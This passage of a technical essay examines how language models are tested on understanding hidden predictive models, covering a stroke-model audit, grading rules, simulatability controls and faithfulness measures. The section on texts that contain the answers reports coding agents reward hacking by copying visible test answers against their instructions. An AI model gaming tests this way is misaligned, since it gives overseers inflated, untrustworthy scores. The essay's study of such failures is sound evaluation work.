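A script without a language model found all 24 flaws. It searched for subgroups defined by up to three conditions, checked the average direction of ten established risk factors, and looked for the largest step in the average curve of each continuous input. None of its 45 reports failed Liu and Yang's check of reported problems.

The comparison favours the script in several ways. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and they gave it the list of risk factors from which the program had drawn the reversals. The reader had to supply that medical knowledge itself. The script also used the same measures as the check, with limits at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass, and the fact that it made no false reports means very little.

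Even with these advantages, the first version of the script found no planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes, so Liu and Yang changed both its search and its measure before the audits began. They got the search wrong at first even though they knew exactly what they had planted, which is a point in favour of a reader that designed a working search in about 16 minutes without being told what was there.

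The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it told the reader that a problem meant an effect in the wrong direction, a group with systematically wrong predictions, or an abrupt step without a clinical basis. These were the three kinds of flaw that had been planted, and the reply format had a slot for each.

Such a hint can matter a great deal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, such as a tag in the picture. None of the three types of explanation helped participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Only one type helped those who had been told, and only when the shortcut was easy to see. Explaining images is very different from querying a clinical model, and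 a language model can search for longer than a volunteer. Still, Liu and Yang concede that their study doesn't show what the reader would find if the prompt didn't list the kinds of problem. An input that the model ignores or a wrong unit of measurement would be a fairer test of a general auditor.

### Hundreds of smaller complaints

Across the 96 runs, the reader reported 1,132 problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them on the models. They had expected about 10% to fail the check, but 655 (60%) did.

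A reported step passed if the average curve jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds across the cut. A subgroup passed if its predictions differed by at least 0.25 from what the separate effects of the inputs implied. A complaint about direction passed if the factor lowered the output on average by any amount. Liu and Yang later examined the models more closely to sort the failures.

| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Present but below 0.25 | True for some patients | Not found |
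|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small steps that really exist in the models. All 409 of these steps were in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines. Their median size was 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%, and one in eight was smaller than 0.05. A reader that reports a step of 0.15 at the right place has described the model correctly, and the prompt did not include the rule that only steps of at least 0.25 would count.

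Averaging causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the output jumps by 0.5 at age 75, but only for the 20% of patients who have atrial fibrillation. The average curve jumps by only 0.1, so a report of the jump fails even though the jump is twice the required size for those patients. Liu and Yang found 79 reports that were true for at least 5% of the training patients but not on average.

So the reader was wrong about the models much less often than the 60% suggests. Only 15% of the checkable reports described things that Liu and Yang could not find, and some of those may be true of the unusual patients the reader invented. But 60% is a reasonable measure of how useful the lists are. The reader was told to list problems that "a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected", and no reviewer would ask for 20 tiny steps to be removed from a model that is built from steps. The reader listed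 an average of 22.5 problems per run for the explainable boosting machines and 19.0 for the boosted trees, compared with 4.1 for the neural networks and 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

When the reader reported that a model had an established risk factor backwards, it was nearly always wrong about the average effect unless the reversal had been planted. These reports were therefore much less reliable than the totals suggest. The reader found the planted reversal in 21 runs, which accounts for at least 21 of the 22 reports that passed. Of the other 92 or so, at most one was right about the average effect, 29 were true for some patients, and 62 described reversals that were not found at all. The 0.25 threshold doesn't explain these errors, because it didn't apply to reports about direction.

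### Reports on clean models

The reader also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and it listed more problems per run on them (17.3 on average) than on the flawed copies (10.0). The first problem on the list passed the check in only six of these runs, and in 11 it was not found in the model. The order of the list is therefore an excellent guide when a model has a large flaw but a poor one otherwise, and an auditor can't know in advance whether there is a large flaw. Nusrat and Nusrat had the same difficulty when they asked a reader to confirm from the weights that healthy networks had no flaws.

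"Clean" only means that Liu and Yang had added nothing to the model. A model trained on hospital records may still have steps that matter, and some of the reports on clean models did pass. A reader can use queries to find a step and measure its size, but not to tell whether it reflects treatment, biology or chance. Lengerich and colleagues separate real steps from noise by comparing how well the stepped curve and a locally straight one explain patient outcomes, but the reader had no outcome data.

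The system instruction may have lengthened the lists of problems. Liu and Yang reused their simulation study's longer instruction, which pushes the reader to answer. The prompt explicitly allowed an empty list, but they did not run the audit with a more cautious instruction for comparison.

Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every report on the model before a person reads it. This would take little effort, since the checks need typical patients' inputs but not their outcomes. The program would remove the reports that aren't true of the model and sort the rest by the size of the step they describe, but someone would still have to decide how large a step must be to matter.

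### From the model to later patients

The last part of each reply was about the world rather than the model. For the clean models, the reader listed a median of 58 unexpected relationships per run. An example would be two deficits that together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. After merging the three runs on each model and removing established risk factors, Liu and Yang had 601 relationships. They also removed any threshold in systolic blood pressure, because its link with outcome in this trial is already known to be U-shaped. *Blood pressure management in ischemic stroke patients undergoing mechanical thrombectomy* describes this link, with the lowest risk at around 150 mmHg.

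To test a relationship, they added it to a logistic regression on all 25 inputs, fitted to the later patients. They counted the relationship as holding if its effect had the predicted direction and the 95% interval excluded zero. They tested three other lists of relationships in the same way. The first came from a regression scan, which searched the training data for the strongest candidates without using any of the models. The second contained the models' strongest interactions according to the H-statistic, and the third contained random pairs of inputs with random directions.

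| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Left after a check on training data | Of these, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 601 | 11% | 103 | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 82 | 30% |
| Models' strongest interactions | 348 | 10% | 79 | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 17 | 12% |

The scan's rate of 28% is higher than the reader's 11% largely because the scan supplied only one run's worth of candidates for each outcome, while the reader's list combined three runs on each of four models and so included many more weak candidates. The check on the training data, which applied the same test to the earlier patients, removes most of this difference and leaves rates of 33% and 30%, which are statistically indistinguishable. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship only once per outcome, 19 of the reader's held, and the scan had already found 16 of those.

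Most of the failures come from the models rather than from the reader. The models' strongest interactions, computed directly, held about as rarely as the relationships the reader listed. Even in the patients used to train the models, only 103 of the reader's 601 relationships passed the test. A flexible model fits a lot of noise in data from 11,749 patients, and an accurate reader reports that noise, as Astra did with the simulated networks. Some of the rejected relationships may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 later patients.

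The reader may also have remembered the trial. Its data have been public since 2011, and the prompt gave the trial's dates, the type of treatment and the fact that it was large and international, though not its name. Knowing the published results could have helped the reader choose plausible relationships, but it could not have revealed where a program had inserted a step.

The probabilities that the reader gave for its relationships were poor predictors of which ones held. Their average squared error was 0.30, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The prompt's wording may explain part of this error. The reader was told to give the probability that a relationship would hold "in the same direction" in later patients, but the grading also required an interval that excluded zero. A relationship that is pure noise keeps its direction half the time but passes the stricter test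 only about 2.5% of the time, so a reader that followed the prompt as written would have looked badly overconfident.

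## When a right answer does not show understanding

Grading rules can also err in the opposite direction and pass readers that know very little about the hidden model.

### What a grader accepts

The hidden model prices the 90-square-metre home from the opening section at 266,000 dollars with four rooms and 260,000 dollars with five. Suppose a reader knows the first price and predicts 272,000 dollars for the second, because it assumes that an extra room makes a home more valuable. A grader that accepts errors of up to 15,000 dollars would pass this answer, although the reader is wrong about the direction of the effect. The grader would also pass a reader that just repeated 266,000 dollars.

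The remedy is to ask for the change itself and accept only errors smaller than that change. The correct change is −$6,000, so a tolerance of $2,000 rejects both +$6,000 and zero, whereas a tolerance of $6,000 or more would accept zero. It also helps to grade a simple guessing program the same way, such as one that always repeats the last price it saw. If that program passes 40% of the questions, a language model's score of 50% is very little evidence that it understands the hidden model.

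A correct number reached by luck is less of a problem if a program tests the whole account. In the simulation study by Liu and Yang, the surrogates had to behave like the network at many points. This kind of check also depends on exact wording. In one audit without tools, GPT-6 Astra correctly named "older farmers, especially women" as the distorted group, but the conditions it wrote described a narrow profile that almost no patient met, so the program marked the audit as a failure. A judge who read only the prose would probably have passed it, and a doctor would have learned where to look, but a hospital that applied the conditions would have missed nearly everyone affected.

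A program can still measure the wrong quantity. For the stroke audit, Liu and Yang first planned to measure a subgroup's error as the average residual left after fitting an additive model. This understates the error because the additive model absorbs part of it. In the earlier example with four equal groups of farmers and non-farmers, a shift of −1.6 left an average residual of only −0.4. Before the first run, they switched to fitting a coefficient for the subgroup together with the other effects, which recovers the full −1.6.

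Open-ended answers, such as a written data analysis, are hard for a program to mark, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. It can recognise a correct point in any wording, but it can also give high marks to confident, well-organised text that gets the numbers wrong. It is safer to use the language model only to extract the factual claims from the answer, and then have a program check each one against the hidden model.

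### Texts that contain the answers

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The coding agents in the study by Singh and colleagues could see the development tests while they designed regression models. Their prompt told them not to write down the answers without building a model, but some did it anyway, most often Codex at its highest effort setting. Suppose a test asks for the output at x₀ = 2 with the other features at 0. If the model's printed text includes the line "at (2, 0, 0) the output is 5.97", the reader can pass by copying the number. The line may be true of the fitted model, but it doesn't help the reader work out the output for any other row.

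These models stood out because they scored much lower on the held-out tests than on the development tests, and the researchers then found the recited answers by inspecting the texts. Without the suspicious models, the two scores correlate at 0.65 across 228 models, so a development score accounts for about 42% of the variation in held-out scores (0.65² = 0.42). Even this overstates the relationship, because leaving out the models with the largest gaps raises the correlation.

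Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions and expected answers behind an interface, so that the agent sees only its score. Generating a new table for every evaluation would also help, since answers saved from an earlier table would be wrong. But the code that prints the description can call the fitted model, so it could compute and print the new answer to an old question. The examiner would therefore have to change the rows and targets in the questions as well as the data.

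### When a stricter reader takes the test

Singh and colleagues also gave the texts of 41 models to GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4o. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.83, so the models kept roughly the same order. But the correlation doesn't show how much the scores rose or fell. It would be 1 even if every model had lost exactly 0.3. With GPT-5.4, boosted trees fell from 0.53 to 0.15, TabPFN and the explainable boosting machine fell to about zero, and small decision trees scored higher. Repeated runs with the same GPT model differed by less than 0.03, so chance can't explain these changes.

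The researchers found that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o tended to answer anyway and was sometimes right by luck. Much of the 0.53 for boosted trees may therefore reflect lucky guesses rather than information in their text. The same explanation fits TabPFN, but is less convincing for the explainable boosting machine, which prints a curve for each feature. In that case, GPT-5.4 may have declined to answer because the text was long, even though it contained the answers.

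The evolved models also had a smaller advantage with the stricter reader. When Singh and colleagues repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the best new model passed 73% of the held-out tests and ordinary linear regression passed 69%, a difference of about six tests. With GPT-4o, the most readable model they highlighted had beaten linear regression by 11 points. The smaller search, which produced 87 models instead of 467, may explain part of the drop. A third reader, Claude Haiku 4.5, was more lenient than GPT-4o, but the researchers had also reworded its prompt, so we can't tell which change mattered.

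Whether declining should count as a failure depends on what the examiner is testing. If the test is of the printed text, a zero is fair, because the text did not supply the answer. If the test is of the reader, a zero for declining is a bad rule, since a wrong guess costs nothing and a lucky one earns a point. Suppose instead that a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. A guess that is right with probability p is then worth

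p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, a reader gains by answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3, it has to be at least 75% sure to break even.

This rule still gives zero both to a reader that declines because the answer is missing and to one that declines because the work is tedious. To distinguish them, the examiner can ask the same question twice, once with a text that contains enough information to answer it and once with a text that doesn't. "Does the output rise with x₁?" has a definite answer if the text is a formula. If the text only ranks features by importance, the right response is that the question can't be answered from the text, and the grader should give that response full marks. Liu and Yang, whose reader refused most audits until they changed its instructions, recommend counting refusals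 separately from wrong answers.

### Predicting the model without reading about it

A language model can also answer correctly from prior knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that this happens often in tests where a language model has to predict a text classifier's outputs. One classifier, for example, guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Some prompts gave the language model only the task and the class names. Others added examples of the classifier's outputs, explanations of how it works, or both.

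Half of the test items were texts the classifier had misclassified, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, a reader given only the task and class names scored more than 70%. Even a reader that matches every correct output must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%. Presumably the reader and the classifier make the same mistakes on misleading texts.

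Explanations usually helped little. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712, on the set of three occupations that included dentists, although the first explanation sounds far more helpful. The reader generally scored lower when told explicitly to simulate the classifier. Explanations helped most when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, because background knowledge was less useful there.

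One fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only told the reader which real class each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method. They recommend including such a fake in any test with hidden names, and using more test items on which the hidden model is wrong. Their readers were all fairly small (up to 15 billion parameters), answered without extended reasoning and worked on familiar tasks, so stronger readers may make better use of explanations. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on size, because a reader that can guess the output doesn't need the explanation.

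### Measuring what the description adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by testing every reader twice, with and without the explanation. In their experiments, the model to be predicted is itself a language model. It receives a row from a table, such as a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A reader then has to predict what it will decide for another real patient who differs in at most two features. If A is the reader's accuracy, the measure is

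gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

The gain is the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the reader's average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so errors fell from 27.5% to 17.9%, a gain of about 35%. Across 18 language models and seven datasets, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

For a regression model, the same calculation uses the average error in the predicted number instead of the error rate. If a reader is off by an average of 8,000 dollars without the description and 2,000 dollars with it, the gain is 75%. If the reader was right without the description, there is nothing to gain, and the question can't show whether the reader used it.

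The gain also depends on which predictor is given the explanation. Averaged over the models, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, removing 34% of its errors. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, removing 23%. Part of the benefit came from fewer false predictions of change. When the decision stayed the same for the second patient, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. An explanation could reduce that error just by making the original decision sound firm.

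In a further control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different language model that had made the same decision. These replacements removed 28% to 33% of the errors, depending on the family of models, while the original explanations removed 30% to 36%. They take the difference as evidence that language models know something about themselves that outsiders don't, but the other models' explanations still provided most of the gain. The same control would work well for a hidden regression model, with the reader given the description of another model fitted to the same data. If the reader's score hardly changes, it mostly reflects the data.

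An average gain can hide explanations that make predictions worse. On a set of moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%, so readers predicted the model better without them. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues examined, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but that is too strong for some of them, because the readers might have got those cases wrong anyway.

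### Neutral names and effects that defy common sense

If a feature is called x₂ instead of "rooms", a reader can't use background knowledge to predict its effect, but a blind guess about direction is still right half the time. In the house-price model, an extra room lowers the price, so a reader that relies on common sense gets the direction wrong every time, and its error shows the examiner what it relied on. Counterintuitive effects like this are therefore a stronger control than renaming features, provided the examiner mixes them with ordinary effects. Otherwise a reader could score well by always reversing its first guess.

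Neutral feature names such as x₅ also remove knowledge that an auditor needs. A reader can report that the output falls as x₅ rises, but it can't call this a fault unless it knows what x₅ represents, such as age. Neutral names therefore suit tests of whether a reader can describe a model, but not tests of whether it can spot a clinical error.

Clues other than names can also give away the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, with 90% confidence, from the weights of one of Ahmed's image classifiers. Ahmed then scrambled the numbers within each block of weights, which reduced the network's accuracy from 82% to 8%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. Opus 5.5 still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45% confidence. The drop in confidence shows that the original weights contributed something, but the input size and number of outputs survived the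 scrambling and were apparently enough for the right answer.

Readers can also learn shortcuts in training. At one stage, Kabra and colleagues found that the language model they were training to simulate small networks had learned to read a value it needed directly from its input instead of processing the weights. Replacing only the weights in the prompt with another network's would reveal this, since a reader that ignores the weights will keep giving the old answer.

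### Whether readable models improve data analysis

These controls make a score more trustworthy, but they don't show that a higher score benefits anyone. Singh and colleagues tested for a benefit using BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Four data-analysis agents answered the questions, first with standard tools and then with a package of ten of the evolved regression models. GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with the experts' and marked its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. The table gives the average marks.

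| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast between agents, because a one-point gain is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one. Codex also had less than two points left to gain. Singh and colleagues say every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but in their detailed results Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 falls from 7.9 to 7.7 on one, a drop within the margin of error.

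Recommending any package might have made the agents more careful, so the researchers used the same prompt to recommend two existing packages of interpretable models. This changed the marks of both Copilot agents by no more than 3.4% in either direction and raised Codex's by just under 3%. The new package therefore contributed something that a recommendation alone did not. That contribution may have come from the package's usage guide rather than its models, since a guide that prompts an agent to report the size and direction of each effect could raise the marks by itself. A fairer comparison would pair an equally good guide with ordinary regression models.

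The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-4o had been the reader in the tests that shaped the evolved models, so a style of text that suits GPT-4o could have helped both in those tests and in the judging. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge may be biased, but point out that the experts' analyses make judging easier. If a few experts marked a sample of the analyses without knowing which tools the agent had used, their marks would resolve much of this doubt.

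Even if the marks are accurate, BLADE tests whether agents can answer questions about data, not about a hidden model. On mortgage applications, for example, HingeEBM's printed coefficients led the agents to report a small effect of gender, and the mark for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. The printed coefficients leave out the hidden part of HingeEBM, so they may be a good summary of the mortgage data but a poor account of what HingeEBM predicts for a particular applicant.

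BLADE also doesn't validate the interpretability score. Singh and colleagues cite a strong correlation between held-out scores and performance in later analysis. But every agent received all ten models in one package, so the experiment can't show whether a model that scores 0.80 helps an agent more than one that scores 0.68.

### What understanding could mean

Predicting the hidden model's outputs is the easiest standard to grade, but a reader who can query the model can meet it by looking up the outputs. A surrogate too long for anyone to follow can also earn full credit.

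A more demanding standard is to answer different kinds of questions consistently. Suppose a reader of f, with x₂ = 0, answers that the output is 10 at x₁ = 1 and 16 at x₁ = 4, and that going from 1 to 4 adds 9. A grader who marks each answer separately would give it two out of three. But 16 − 10 is 6, so the reader isn't using the same understanding of f for all three answers. Similarly, a reader contradicts itself if it calls the output monotone in a feature but reports that it rises at one point and falls at another. A grader can check for such contradictions without an answer key. But a reader that consistently uses one wrong formula will pass these checks, so consistency is evidence of understanding only when the answers are also accurate.

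Someone who understands a model can usually describe it briefly. A good account of f is that x₁ adds 3 per unit above 2, that x₂ raises or lowers the output depending on x₃, and that x₄ does nothing. An examiner could test this by limiting the surrogate to ten terms and measuring how much of the variation it reproduces. Liu and Yang expect a surrogate shorter than their reader's to be less faithful. Some models may have no good short account, and then the best answer is a rough summary and a statement of how much it misses.

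Finally, a reader should recognize what it has not established, such as that the model is monotonic when it has only queried the model. Asking for a probability with each answer makes this measurable. The stroke audit compared pairs of relationships in which one held in later patients and the other did not. The reader had given the higher probability to the one that held in about 66% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those probabilities were about patients, though, and a test of understanding would need probabilities for claims about the model.

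Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, propose a definition with three parts: a language model should follow the instructions, predict correctly and rely on the factors that it says it relies on. Their tests use 15 tables, such as loan applications and medical records, and the language model predicts real outcomes, not the outputs of a fitted model. To check the last part, they ask it to rank the features by influence. They then remove one feature at a time from the whole table, repeat the predictions and rank the features by how much accuracy falls. The agreement between the two rankings is

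ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. With three features, swapping the top two gives 1 − 6 × 2/24 = 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested nine language models, most of them small, and found some that were accurate but gave a misleading account of what their predictions depended on. Only a few were both accurate and faithful. A test of accuracy alone would not distinguish the two groups. However, Li and colleagues' method can underrate features that are closely correlated. If a table contains both the lowest and the highest credit score and the two nearly always move together, removing either one barely affects accuracy, so both will rank near the bottom even if the language model relies on credit scores more than on anything else. The method also allows for removing groups of features together, which would fix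 this as long as the examiner knows which ones belong together.

The same idea applies to a language model that learns about a hidden model by querying it. The examiner could ask which query results an answer rests on, then withhold those results and repeat the question. If the language model gives the same answer with the same confidence, its stated reasons probably weren't the real ones.

### Whether running experiments counts

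The best results with query access came from readers that wrote code, ran it on the hidden model and reported the output. This can reasonably be called understanding. Engineers learn how a sealed device behaves by testing it, and they aren't expected to do the arithmetic in their heads. The reader also has to decide what to compare, notice odd results and choose the next test. Liu and Yang describe the useful ability as automated experimentation, in which the code is only an instrument.

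One argument against treating a right answer as understanding is that a simple program can produce one. A few lines of code can find a crossing point in any suitable model by repeatedly halving an interval, but we wouldn't say that the code understands house prices or strokes. A reader that runs this code and copies the result into its reply may have learned only that number. In the stroke audit, a script without a language model found one more flaw than the reader did.

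But the understanding behind that script belonged to the people who wrote it, who knew what to look for. By the same reasoning, a reader that works out for itself what to search for deserves the same credit as they do. That credit, though, is for knowing how models tend to go wrong and how to find out, which someone can know before seeing the model in question.

So running the right experiments is good evidence that a reader knows how to investigate models, but weaker evidence that it understands this one. To test whether it does, an examiner could let the reader explore, then remove the prediction function and ask questions that the reader had no reason to prepare for. For example, if the reader has measured the effect of x₂ in f, the examiner could ask which value of x₂ gives the highest output when x₃ = −1. ExplorationBench used a similar arrangement for its altered programming language.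 If the reader may keep a surrogate of 128 terms, it can pass by evaluating the surrogate, so correct answers would again be weak evidence of understanding. Limiting the reader to half a page of notes would show how much it had learned about the model and could use without running anything.
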